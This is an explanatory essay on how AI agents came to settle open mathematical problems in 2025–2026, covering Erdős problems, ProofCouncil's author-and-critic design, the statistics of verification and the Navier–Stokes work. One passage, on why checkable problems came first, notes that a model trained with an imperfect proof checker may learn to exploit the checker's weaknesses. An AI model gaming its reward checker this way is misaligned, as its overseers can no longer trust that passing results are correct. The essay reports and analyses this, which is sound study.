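# Can AI agents solve important research problems on their own, and what evidence would settle forecasts of their progress?

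## The claims and the words they depend on

During 2026, artificial intelligence systems settled a long series of open problems in mathematics, which are precisely stated questions that specialists have published as unanswered. Some had occupied specialists for decades. Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?*, an account of that summer, places the turning point around the middle of May. Each system is built around a large language model, a program that learns from enormous quantities of text. Many of the best-known results came from the models of two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. People now argue mostly about whether these successes mean that machines will soon settle most of the important questions in mathematics, and then in physics.

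### Basic terms

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools such as search, code and a proof checker, so it can work through many steps without a new human prompt. The harness is the software around the model that supplies the tools, a memory and a procedure to follow.

A conjecture is a mathematical statement that somebody has proposed as true but nobody has proved. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left 1,179 of them, by the count in Semafor's *AI solves tens of unsolved math problems* (2026). One holds that for every whole number n from 2 upwards, 4/n is the sum of three fractions with 1 on top. For example, 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. Confirming it for a billion more values of n would not settle the conjecture, but a proof would, because a proof is a chain of logical steps that covers every n at once. A counterexample, meaning a single n for which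 no three such fractions work, would disprove it.

The Jacobian conjecture shows how compact a counterexample can be. It concerned polynomial maps, which use polynomial formulas to move the points of a space. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how it stretches volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, no two points can land in the same place. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude Fable to find a map whose determinant is −2 at every point but that sends three different points to the same place, as Fortune (2026) reported.

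Anyone with algebra software can check that. Long proofs are harder to check, so mathematicians increasingly write them in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Translating a statement and its proof into such a language is called formalization. People then only have to judge the statement match, which is whether the theorem in the formal language is the one mathematicians meant.

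### The positions

The boldest forecast comes from the Polish mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki. In August 2026 he extrapolated from a rate of a thousand or more proved conjectures a month and predicted that by the end of the year "almost all, say 99% of the current questions" would be completely solved, and that humans would understand rather few of the answers. *How much has discovery accelerated?*, a survey of discovery rates from the evaluation group METR, reprints the passage as an example of an extreme view.

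Terence Tao, a Fields medalist at UCLA, expected something more limited when he spoke to the magazine Live Science in 2025 for *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*. He said that within a few years AI would try thousands or even tens of thousands of conjectures and solve many of them, including a few high-profile ones. He thought the most famous problems would probably resist, since dozens of people had already tried the standard techniques on them. Two of those famous problems were solved about a year later. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) records that OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, and that Alpöge and internal Claude models settled the Riemann hypothesis, on the distribution of prime numbers, in November.

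Others extend the forecast beyond mathematics. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the journalist Kevin Roose, who thinks almost nobody has allowed for models that "just keep plowing through every discipline" as they have through mathematics.

Two writers on physics reject that extension. In *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, the astrophysicist Adam Frank (2026) compares mathematics to chess. Both exist entirely inside formal rules, he argues, so machines that apply rules step by step were always going to do well at them, and people gave the machines the problems and the record of earlier work. The rest of science, he says, begins with experiment. Nobody derives mountains, planets or societies from axioms, so somebody has to observe that they exist before anyone can explain them. This point about experiment is harder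 to answer than the comparison with chess. Formal rules make a proof easy to check but not easy to find, and as Live Science points out, mathematics is not finite as chess is.

Hontas Farmer (2026), in *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics*, distinguishes solving a problem in mathematics from solving one in physics. A valid proof settles a mathematical question however the universe behaves, whereas a consistent physical theory may describe a universe that is not ours. Farmer's example is general relativity. Einstein's theory accounted for a drift in Mercury's orbit of about 43 arcseconds per century, but astronomers already knew that number. Physicists wanted a new prediction, and the theory gave one that observers of the 1919 eclipse set out to check: starlight passing the Sun should bend twice as much as a Newtonian estimate gives. Quantum gravity already has several candidate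 theories, including string theory and loop quantum gravity, but lacks the experimental evidence to choose between them. Another candidate from an AI would need the same evidence.

Naskręcki and Farmer could both be right, because Naskręcki's forecast is about questions that a proof can settle and Farmer's objection is about those that only observation can. Many calculations and derivations in theoretical physics fall between the two. They have a definite answer, so Farmer's argument does not apply to them.

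### The unit distance result

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture of Erdős about a question he raised in 1946. The question is how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős did better by rescaling the grid so that "one unit" became a distance that occurs unusually often between grid points. This yields about $n^{1+C/\log\log n}$ pairs for some constant C. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the count rises only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, meaning that the maximum is at most $n^{1+o(1)}$, where o(1) is a quantity that tends to zero. The best proven upper limit, a constant times $n^{4/3}$, dates from 1984.

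The model's construction gives at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs for infinitely many n, for some fixed δ > 0. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ = 0.014 works. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified proof in which δ is about $6 \times 10^{-38}$. Even that value refutes Erdős's conjecture, because δ stays fixed as n grows.

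The construction generalizes the old grid. Each grid point (a, b) can be read as the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. The grid then becomes the Gaussian integers, a number system with its own primes. Erdős used more and more primes within this one system, whereas the model's proof keeps the set of primes fixed and uses ever larger number systems. Each of these forms a lattice, a regular array of points, in a space with many coordinates, each of which is a plane. The lattices contain a great many elements whose length is exactly 1 in every coordinate. The proof takes all the lattice points inside a bounded window and projects them onto a single coordinate. Any two points that differ by one of those elements land exactly one unit apart in the plane. Established theory about "infinite class field towers" guarantees that suitable number systems exist.

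OpenAI ran a general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems, without a harness for searching through proof strategies. The model generated the mathematics in one shot. People then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to help improve the exposition, and outside mathematicians checked the work.

Nine of those mathematicians attached comments to the simplified proof. W. T. Gowers writes that he first misheard the news, thought the model had proved Erdős's bound, and spent an evening wondering whether it would soon be all over for mathematicians. He was relieved to learn the next morning that it was a disproof, because he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, whereas a proof seemed to need a major new idea. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the right group of experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent similar hours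 looking for one, though nobody had a reason to assemble them. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for one and failed. Even OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new" (*OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*).

All this helps explain why this problem was solved, but it was less useful for predicting which problems would be solved next. Gowers himself bet that progress would not plateau. By August an OpenAI model had produced ten more results. thezvi's list of them includes positive theorems as well as disproofs. One of the theorems gives the maximum volume, in every dimension, of a convex body whose centroid is its only interior lattice point.

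### Five words

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) complains of a "neverending shell game" in which sceptics dismiss each AI success and name a new feat that would impress them. Enthusiasts can make a similar mistake by counting any success towards the most ambitious version of their claim. Both sides can guard against this by agreeing beforehand on what the words mean.

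In the weaker sense, to "solve" a problem is to establish, by a correct proof or disproof, whether the statement is true. Naskręcki's forecast uses the word this way, and a month later, in Nauka w Polsce's *Dr Naskręcki* (2026), he asked whether people have to understand mathematics at all for it to advance civilization. The stronger sense requires that people learn why the statement holds and can use the reason. Frank cites an open letter in which leading mathematicians call problem-solving a proxy for "conceptual understanding and insight". Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects the new ideas to have many uses if and when the relevant mathematicians absorb them. Lean and expert readers can test within weeks whether a problem is solved in the weaker sense. The evidence for the stronger sense is later work that builds on the result, which takes years to appear. Thomas Bloom, who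 runs a website on Erdős's problems, asked whether the unit distance result had taught anyone something new about discrete geometry, and answered with "a moderated yes".

"Most" needs a denominator, the number of problems attempted or listed. In the weak reading, the denominator is a list that somebody wrote before the attempts, so anyone can calculate the share. In the strong reading, it is every problem mathematicians now regard as open. Naskręcki excluded questions that people ask later, but nobody has a catalogue of the current ones, so nobody can say when 99 per cent of them have been solved. Tao's expectation needs no denominator because it is a count, but thousands of solved conjectures could still be a small share of all open problems. Any share of problems attempted must also include the failures. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, Tao described "scattered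 successes among a big sea of unreported failures", and OpenAI's Noam Brown said of the ten August results that the company had tried other major problems and made no progress. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) compared the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release with the about 4,000 that the model received.

How "important" a problem is depends on whom one asks and when. In a weak sense, an important problem is one that specialists cared about while it was open. The unit distance problem qualifies, since Erdős offered $500 for it and Bloom listed it among the top ten Erdős problems on 16 April 2026, a month before it was solved. In a stronger sense, an important problem is one whose solution changes a field by bringing in new theory. Bloom doubts that the counterexample does this as much as a proof of the conjecture would have. Daniel Litt, another of the nine,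 adds that many people in his own area, algebraic and arithmetic geometry, work on programs rather than problems, and a program has no single statement to prove. In August, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) still traced AI's greatest mathematical successes to the questions of one man. Rankings made before the problems were solved can test whether they were important in the weak sense. Later judgements are suspect in both directions, since a solved problem tends to look easier than it was.

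"Soon" is hard to test mostly because people leave out the date. Naskręcki set a deadline of 31 December 2026, but the figures from OpenAI's October release are far below 99 per cent. Tao's "next few years" is less precise, though events could still contradict it. His record on dates is decent. In 2023 he predicted that AI could be a reliable co-author in mathematical research by 2026, and The Decoder judges that this came true. In physics, "soon" also depends on how long experiments take, which better reasoning can only partly shorten.

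Of these words, "autonomously" has the widest range of meanings. Ernest Ryu of UCLA spent about twelve hours over three days in October 2025 working with ChatGPT on a 42-year-old question about an optimization method. The model kept producing wrong proofs with useful pieces in them. Ryu checked each one and fed the correct parts back until he had a proof of a simplified version, and the full result followed a few days later. Nobody would call that autonomous, but OpenAI does use the word for the unit distance problem, and Gowers writes of "no human intervention" once the model had the problem. That is autonomy in the weak sense, from prompt to proof. The strong sense also includes choosing the problem and checking the answer, which people did here. The METR survey warns that a generic prompt can hide expertise in the choice of problems, in the training and in the verification. *Did AI Just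 Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) raises a related issue, the human research that came before the Navier–Stokes solution. Prompts and logs, where companies publish them, can show what happened between prompt and proof. It is much harder to establish how much a model's result depends on the papers in its training data; Wood remarks that the model is in some sense familiar with all of them.

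### From April 2025 to December 2026

In April 2025, nineteen months before the Riemann hypothesis was resolved, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that language models had memorized nearly every known fact but, as far as he knew, had not made a single discovery.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Patel remarks that models have made no discovery | *How much has discovery accelerated?* |
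| July 2025 | Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students | djbinder |
| October 2025 | Ryu and ChatGPT settle a 42-year-old question about Nesterov's optimization method | Quanta Magazine |
| November 2025 | Tao and colleagues report on 67 problems they gave to Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve; it improved on the best known result for 23 | Quanta Magazine |
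| February 2026 | AI tools have helped with around 100 Erdős problems, at first by finding existing solutions | Semafor |
| February 2026 | In the First Proof challenge, models solve over half of ten research-level questions within a week, with varying autonomy | Quanta Magazine |
| 20 May 2026 | OpenAI announces the disproof of the unit distance conjecture | OpenAI |
| 19 July 2026 | Alpöge and Claude Fable refute the Jacobian conjecture | Fortune |
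| August 2026 | OpenAI releases ten results from its unreleased model Astra | thezvi |
| August 2026 | Naskręcki forecasts that 99% of current questions will fall by the end of the year | *How much has discovery accelerated?* |
| 8 September 2026 | OpenAI announces its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem | Plus Maths |
| 6 October 2026 | OpenAI releases full or partial solutions to 372 problems | Leech and colleagues |
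| 20 November 2026 | Alpöge and internal Claude models prove the Riemann hypothesis | djbinder |
| 2 December 2026 | djbinder publishes an attempt to quantify the wave of results | djbinder |

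## How agent systems attack an open problem

AI companies have mostly not published the prompts and exchanges behind their best-known results, as Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) note in *FrontierMath Erdős*. The agent ProofCouncil is easier to follow from start to finish. A team from ETH Zurich and other institutions released it in July 2026 with its code and prompts. *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) works through one case in detail, Erdős problem 539.

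In this problem, each of n different positive whole numbers is divided by the greatest common divisor it shares with each number in the set, including itself. The goal is to find the smallest possible number of different quotients. The numbers 4 and 6, whose greatest common divisor is 2, give three quotients: 4/2 = 2, 6/2 = 3, and 1 from dividing each number by itself. Larger sets can have fewer quotients than members. For example, the 27 numbers $2^i 3^j$ in which i and j are whole numbers from 0 to 9 that add up to 9, 10 or 11 give only 20 quotients. Before ProofCouncil ran, the published bounds put the minimum between the orders of $n^{1/2}$ and $n^{2/3}$.

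### The statement and the literature

An agent first needs a problem statement that is complete without the paper it came from. Besides a few Erdős problems, the ProofCouncil team collected 30 questions from working mathematicians. GPT-5.5-Pro, an OpenAI model, screened each statement for gaps and mistakes, and the team corrected faulty ones with the mathematician who had sent them. Still, two of the 21 outputs that mathematicians reviewed solved an easier problem than intended. The part of ProofCouncil that criticizes proofs is unlikely to catch this error, because it interprets the statement the same way as the part that writes them.

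Misreadings were far more common in an earlier project at Google DeepMind. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran an agent called Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems. It produced 63 technically correct solutions, but 50 of them answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask. Aletheia had often picked the wrong one of two standard meanings of a term. For problem 75, Erdős had misstated the question in his own paper, and the website had copied his wording accurately.

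A literature search then yields either a finished solution or partial results to build on. Models are good at finding solutions that people have forgotten. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke report in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that GPT-5 located published solutions to ten Erdős problems that Bloom's website did not list as solved. Searches usually fail by missing earlier work. On problem 539, Béla Bollobás and Imre Leader had announced in 2009 that $n^{2/3}$ was not the answer, but they seem never to have published a proof, and the ProofCouncil team does not claim priority over them. Feng and colleagues spent longer tracing earlier solutions and intended meanings than checking the proofs, and their count of new autonomous solutions fell from nine to five in the process. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper turned out to answer problem 1089, though its authors apparently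 did not know they had solved an Erdős problem. A model may also reproduce an argument it absorbed in training without any search, which Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism".

### Repeated attempts

In ProofCouncil, an agent called the author writes the proof. It runs on GPT-5.5-Pro with web search and code execution. It keeps the proof in one file and its ideas and dead ends in another, so later rounds can pick up where earlier ones stopped. It can hand a heavy computation to a coding agent that has algebra software. It can also ask the council, three models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI that answer without seeing one another's replies.

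For problem 539, the proof replaces each number with the list of exponents in its prime factorization, so $2^i 3^j$ becomes the point (i, j). Dividing one number by its greatest common divisor with another then means subtracting the second point from the first and replacing negative entries with zero. The construction starts from sets like the 27 numbers above and repeatedly combines shifted copies of a set in a space of more dimensions. Each repetition lowers the upper bound's exponent, from 2/3 to 4/7, then 8/15, then 16/31, and so on towards 1/2. The old lower bound already had exponent 1/2, so this settles the exponent, though not the exact rate of growth.

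On other problems, the author often kept patching one gap without getting closer to a solution. Schmitt and colleagues suggest running several authors in parallel, which would cost more. Bolzano, a system from Prague, similarly gives several provers the same problem and notes, and none sees what the others write in that round (Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues, *Bolzano*, 2026).

The case for many attempts rests on a simple formula. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the rest, then all k attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, and the chance of at least one success is

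$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With p = 1%, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of success and three hundred give 95%.

The formula fails when the attempts share a blind spot. Suppose a model's success rate averages 1% per attempt across ten problems. If the rate is 1% on every problem, a hundred attempts at each should solve about six of them. But the average is also 1% if the model succeeds 10% of the time on one problem and never on the other nine, because every attempt at those nine lacks the same idea. A hundred attempts at each would almost certainly solve only the one problem, and a million attempts would solve no more. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that the formula gives only an upper limit when success rates vary. They also show that, under a standard model of how difficulty varies, the share of unsolved problems shrinks as a power of k, which is much slower than the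 formula's exponential decline.

Noam Brown of OpenAI, whom thezvi quotes, said after the August release that the company had not spent much on each problem and could push much further. More computing power would help with the problems its model Astra failed to solve only if each attempt had at least a small chance of success. Failures alone cannot show whether that chance was small or zero. A hundred independent failures in a row are good evidence that it is below about 3%, but they do not reliably distinguish 1% from 0%.

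A different model may find an approach that the first one missed. One of the August results, which Astra proved, is a stronger form of a result Henry Yuen proved in 2016. Yuen had set GPT-5.5 to work on the stronger form a month before the release, and it made little progress. After the release, Levent Alpöge gave the ten problems to Claude Fable, with a generic prompt and no internet access, and had solutions to five within a day. He reported that the two models found essentially the same argument for only one of those five. This is decent evidence that different models try different arguments, but weak evidence of how Fable would do on a fresh list, because Alpöge already knew the problems were solvable.

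### The critic

After each round, ProofCouncil's critic, which is also GPT-5.5-Pro, goes through the proof paragraph by paragraph, looks up the results the proof cites, and reports errors and gaps. The critic normally keeps its earlier reviews so it can track whether the author has addressed them, but ProofCouncil wipes this history every three rounds. If the critic accepts a proof, a new copy of the critic with no history audits it again. The run ends when this copy also accepts the proof and the author has marked it as ready, or when the rounds, budget or time run out.

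This design was used in the second round of the First Proof challenge, which had ten new research problems. On the tenth problem, the critic with a history accepted incomplete proofs seven times, and fresh critics rejected them all. On the eighth, a critic accepted a proof that relied on a technical claim its references did not support, but the human referees rejected the proof. On the third, the critic rejected every version of a proof that the referees judged correct, subject to minor revisions.

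Schmitt and colleagues later gave the faulty eighth proof to GPT-5.5-Pro again. The model partly identified the weak point but rated the proof as needing only minor revisions. After it was given a human solution, it identified the missing piece as substantial. Finding a gap is evidently easier than judging its size, and an open problem has no human solution for comparison.

*Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that a false step is hard to spot because everything after it can follow logically. In a system with shared notes, such as Bolzano, later agents may build on a false lemma (an intermediate result) with increasing confidence once the verifier has accepted it.

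More careful checking procedures help. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) compared four procedures on 21 proofs. Three ordinary procedures repeatedly accepted invalid proofs. The fourth, which examined each step strictly, rejected all ten invalid proofs and accepted eight of the eleven valid ones. It rejected one of the other three because it took a definition literally where experts assume an unstated convention. The test was small, and a larger study, *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), found that 20 leading models still fell short of expert-level agreement, even on contest problems.

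### Why the checker matters as much as the prover

Suppose 1% of attempted proofs are correct, and a checker accepts every correct one and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it accepts all 100 correct proofs and 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones. The checker has judged 95% of the attempts correctly, but only 100 of the 595 proofs it accepted, or about 17%, are correct.

In general, if f is the share of wrong attempts that the checker accepts, the share of accepted proofs that are right is

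$$\frac{p}{p+f(1-p)}.$$

Doubling the prover's success rate to 2% raises this share from 17% to 29%, as does halving the checker's false acceptance rate to 2.5%.

A system that keeps trying until a proof passes the check will return a correct one 17% of the time, however many attempts it makes. If the problem is harder and only 0.1% of attempts are correct, the figure drops to 2%. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan found this kind of ceiling in programming, where test suites did the checking (*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, 2024). When they penalized wrong programs that passed, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

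A second check helps to the extent that its mistakes differ from those of the first. Two independent checks would let through 0.25% of the wrong proofs, and 80% of the proofs they accepted would be right. If both overlook the same errors, the second adds nothing. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) therefore treats repeated checks as votes by jurors with correlated opinions. ProofCouncil's fresh critic removes one source of correlation, the shared history, but the critic is still the same model that wrote the proof.

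Another option is to make the checker stricter, though this usually means rejecting some correct proofs. The grading procedure in *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) cut false acceptances of proofs written in ordinary language by a factor of up to 2.5, but it also rejected more valid proofs, and overall agreement with human graders did not improve. Stricter checking can still be worthwhile in a search because experts spend less time on wrong proofs, even though the system needs more attempts to replace the valid ones it rejects.

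Aletheia's results suggest that the 17% figure is realistic. Its built-in checker let through 212 of the 700 responses, and mathematicians could give a definite verdict on 200 of those. They judged 137 of the 200 fundamentally flawed and 63 (31.5%) correct. Only 13 (6.5%) were correct and also answered the intended question.

### Selecting, formalizing and writing up

ProofCouncil returns the first proof that passes both critics, but a system with many parallel attempts has to choose among them. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), the share of problems with at least one right answer rose above 95% as the number of attempts grew, but the usual methods of picking an answer stopped improving before 100 attempts. One such method is to take the most common answer. Bay and Yearick explain that if the answer a system tends to give most often is wrong, more attempts only make the vote more likely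 to pick it.

People often choose which of a system's attempts to use. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that, for some problems in the first round of First Proof, staff picked the best of a few attempts. The company at first thought its proof for the second problem was probably right, but withdrew that judgement after the organizers and other mathematicians commented. Selection can also lose good proofs. Bolzano attempted about 3,800 problems and flagged 485 outputs as promising. Its developers estimate that 214 of these solve the problem, but nobody systematically reviewed the outputs that weren't flagged.

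The next step is to translate the chosen argument into Lean. For problem 539, OpenAI's Codex formalized the main steps, including the exponent 1/2. A sharper upper bound, $n^{1/2}e^{C\sqrt{\log n}}$ for some constant C, has only an ordinary proof so far. Formalization can fail even when the mathematics is right, because an argument may use standard results that Lean's library, Mathlib, does not contain. The agent then has to prove those first, and Adamczewski and Bloom warn that this can take more work than the argument itself.

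With a formal checker, f in the calculation above becomes zero, so every accepted proof is correct whatever the value of p. But fewer proofs are accepted. If the agent can formalize one correct argument in five, 10,000 attempts yield 20 accepted proofs, all correct, instead of 595. The success rate per attempt falls from 1% to 0.2%, so a 95% chance of success takes about 1,500 attempts instead of 300. A computer can check those attempts, so people only have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem.

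Agent systems can also use Lean during the search, as *MechMath Agent Team* (Cao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) does. One agent splits a problem into lemmas and writes proofs in ordinary language, and another tests them in Lean. After a failure, the system can repeat the subtask with a fresh agent, return to planning or try a new approach. Each agent works in its own folder and passes on only validated results, which limits the spread of false lemmas.

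Last comes the write-up. Several mathematicians found ProofCouncil's proofs so dense that anyone outside the exact subfield would need an expanded version.

### OpenAI's ten August results

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of Astra. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model found the arguments, people used the same model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then formalized each argument in Lean with help from OpenAI staff.

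| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Sphere packing | New upper limits on how densely equal balls can fill high-dimensional space |
| Binary and spherical codes | Exponentially better limits on the size of a code whose entries must differ by a given minimum |
| Non-sofic groups | A group that lacks soficity, a kind of approximability by simpler groups that Mikhail Gromov introduced in 1999 |
| Connes's rigidity conjecture | A disproof: certain groups are not determined uniquely by the operator algebras built from them |
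| Arithmetic circuits | New lower limits on the work of computing the permanent, a relative of the determinant |
| Quantum parallel repetition | If two players cannot be sure of winning a quantum game once, their chance of winning many simultaneous copies falls exponentially |
| Closest vector problem | Finding even a roughly nearest point of a lattice is hard, a question related to post-quantum cryptography |
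| Ehrhart's volume conjecture | The largest volume, in every dimension, of a convex body whose centroid is its only interior lattice point |
| Multicolour Ramsey numbers | A lower limit for triangles that grows faster than exponentially (Erdős problem 183) |
| Extremal graph theory | Answers to Erdős problems 146 and 180 |

The tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for their models, would have cost about $2,000 for all ten solutions, or an average of $200 per result. ProofCouncil's recorded cost was similar, at about $213 per problem on the researchers' questions and $350 in First Proof. In First Proof, a single query to GPT-5.5-Pro cost about $12, and this approach solved four of nine problems, while ProofCouncil solved six. The ProofCouncil figures include failures, but OpenAI's covers only the ten problems that Astra solved. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI did not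 say how many other problems it had paid to attempt without reaching a solution. The $2,000 also excludes the manuscripts, the Lean work and the development of Astra.

SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the manuscripts run to 249 pages and that the Lean files contain no "sorry", the word that marks a step as unproved.

The literature step went less well. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University says that the sphere-packing proof depends on an argument he and a collaborator published in 2016 but does not credit them. The key step for the non-sofic group combines ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. OpenAI had announced that there had been no progress toward the main results for at least a decade, and later changed the wording. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge thinks the company's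 mathematicians did try to attribute the ideas correctly and blames the publicity around the paper. Lean could not have caught any of this because a missing citation does not make a proof invalid.

OpenAI also released a model's account of the thinking behind each solution. Yuen found the one for quantum parallel repetition interesting but opaque. He thought he might be able to check the calculations in an afternoon, but he would still not know why anyone would have tried that approach.

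### Why checkable problems came first

The calculation with f also helps explain the order in which AI systems improved. Companies train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones, so they need a way to tell the two apart. The OpenAI researcher Hsu told Scientific American that reasoning models were at first very good at tasks that are easy to verify, such as math problems with one numerical answer. Proofs are harder to grade. With the imperfect checker described above, five of every six rewards would go to wrong proofs, and Stroebl and colleagues warn that a model trained this way may learn to exploit the checker's weaknesses.

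Answers to research problems are easiest to check when the problem asks for an object, such as a graph or a polynomial. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was such an object. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the vast majority of open problems instead ask for a proof of a general statement. Lean can check many of these proofs automatically, provided someone can write the statement using the definitions in Mathlib. Few fields outside mathematics have a comparable way to check results. Programmers have test suites, but a wrong program can pass them. Most other research still relies on the judgement of people or of models like ProofCouncil's critic.

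## What humans contributed to the best-known results

A mathematical result goes through six stages: choosing the problem, stating it precisely, finding the key idea, steering the work when attempts stall, checking the proof and writing it up. Either people or agents can do each stage, so the stages give a rough scale of autonomy. It ranges from a model that only tidies up the manuscript to an agent that picks its own question and returns a checked, readable answer.

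Counting the stages an agent completed would be misleading, so it is more useful to record who did what at each stage. Finding the key idea of a proof is much better evidence that agents can do research than checking and writing up a human proof, even though it counts as one stage rather than two.

A public online catalogue of AI results in mathematics uses a simpler scheme with three tiers. A result is "AI-discovered" if the model produced the central proof or object and people verified it and wrote it up. It is "AI co-developed" if people led the proof and the model supplied essential steps. It is "AI-assisted" if people led the work and the model helped in some other material way, such as building search software or checking proofs. The catalogue leaves out papers in which AI only wrote text, drew figures or ran routine checks.

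These tiers mostly describe the key idea, and leave out who chose the problem and how often people intervened. The top tier includes both the unit distance disproof, which OpenAI's model generated in one shot, and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, although staff redirected the agents partway through that one. The definition of the top tier also has people checking the proof and writing it up, but agents now do much of that too.

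### What the Navier–Stokes problem asks

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}+(u\cdot\nabla)u=\nu\Delta u-\nabla p+f,\qquad \nabla\cdot u=0.$$

Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f is an outside force such as gravity. The first equation is Newton's second law for a small piece of fluid, and the second means the fluid is incompressible. The term $(u\cdot\nabla)u$ describes how a flow carries its own motion along, which can concentrate the motion in one place. The friction term $\nu\Delta u$ tends to smooth the motion out.

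A flow "blows up" if it starts smooth but its speed grows without limit within a finite time. Real fluids can't do this, so a blow-up would mark a point where the equations stop describing them. Without an outside force, a smooth flow in three dimensions stays smooth for at least a short time, and forever if it starts gently enough. Nobody knew whether every such flow stays smooth forever.

The Clay Mathematics Institute made the Navier–Stokes problem one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, with a prize of a million dollars. The official description, Fefferman's *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation* (2022), asks for a proof of any one of four statements. Statement A is that without an outside force, every smooth flow in unbounded space stays smooth forever. Statement C is that for some smooth starting flow and some smooth force, no smooth solution lasts forever.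 B and D are the corresponding statements for flows that are periodic in space. Fefferman offered the choice to give solvers "reasonable leeway" while keeping the heart of the problem.

However, proving C would not necessarily refute A. A blow-up without a force would prove C and refute A, because a force of zero counts as smooth, but a blow-up that needs a force would prove C and leave A open.

Allowing a force may sound like a giveaway. One can write down almost any flow that blows up, put it into the first equation and solve for the force that would produce it:

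$$f=\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}+(u\cdot\nabla)u-\nu\Delta u+\nabla p.$$

However, f has to stay smooth even at the moment of blow-up. Terms on the right grow without limit, so they have to cancel very precisely, and the hard part is finding a flow in which they do.

### The human route to a blow-up

From 2013, most researchers looked for blow-ups by simulating a promising flow on a computer and then proving that the numerical errors were too small to matter. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain, instead worked by hand and allowed an outside force. Tao (2026) explains that their method starts with a flow and repeatedly adds small, localized ripples at ever finer scales. The larger motion amplifies each new ripple exponentially until the ripple dominates, and then the next is added. By 2023 the two had used this method to produce a blow-up in a version of the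 Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Each ripple needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was not smooth.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge worked together privately to close that gap, using Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Buckmaster says progress was slow for most of a year. On 15 August 2026 they obtained blow-ups with a smooth force for the Euler equations and the related Boussinesq equations, and a week later they had verified the proof in Lean. They had already done the same for fluid flow through a porous medium. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, describes the work as building on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's.

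Buckmaster credits the basic idea of the programme to those two mathematicians, not to himself or any language model. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* quotes his statement, in which he called the first proof a model generated for the pair "the most horrendous I have ever read". He and Alpöge then spent weeks trying to understand it and make it readable.

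This work is hard to place in one of the three tiers. A model generated the proof, which suggests "AI-discovered", but people had designed and were steering the programme it worked within, which suggests "AI co-developed".

### OpenAI's 88 hours

OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize problems, and they set the model to work on all the open ones. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that different groups of agents received different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some worked on version A or B and others on C or D. The agents could run code, read a cached copy of the internet and exchange messages within their group.

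The staff also set some easier problems, including whether the Euler equations can blow up without any outside force. Nearly 100 agents showed in about 50 hours that the equations can. The staff then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising of the big problems, moved agents to it from the others, and put the Euler solution into the prompts. Later they used Codex to gather the most useful insights from each group and added these to follow-up prompts. When a further-trained version of the model became available, they switched to it.

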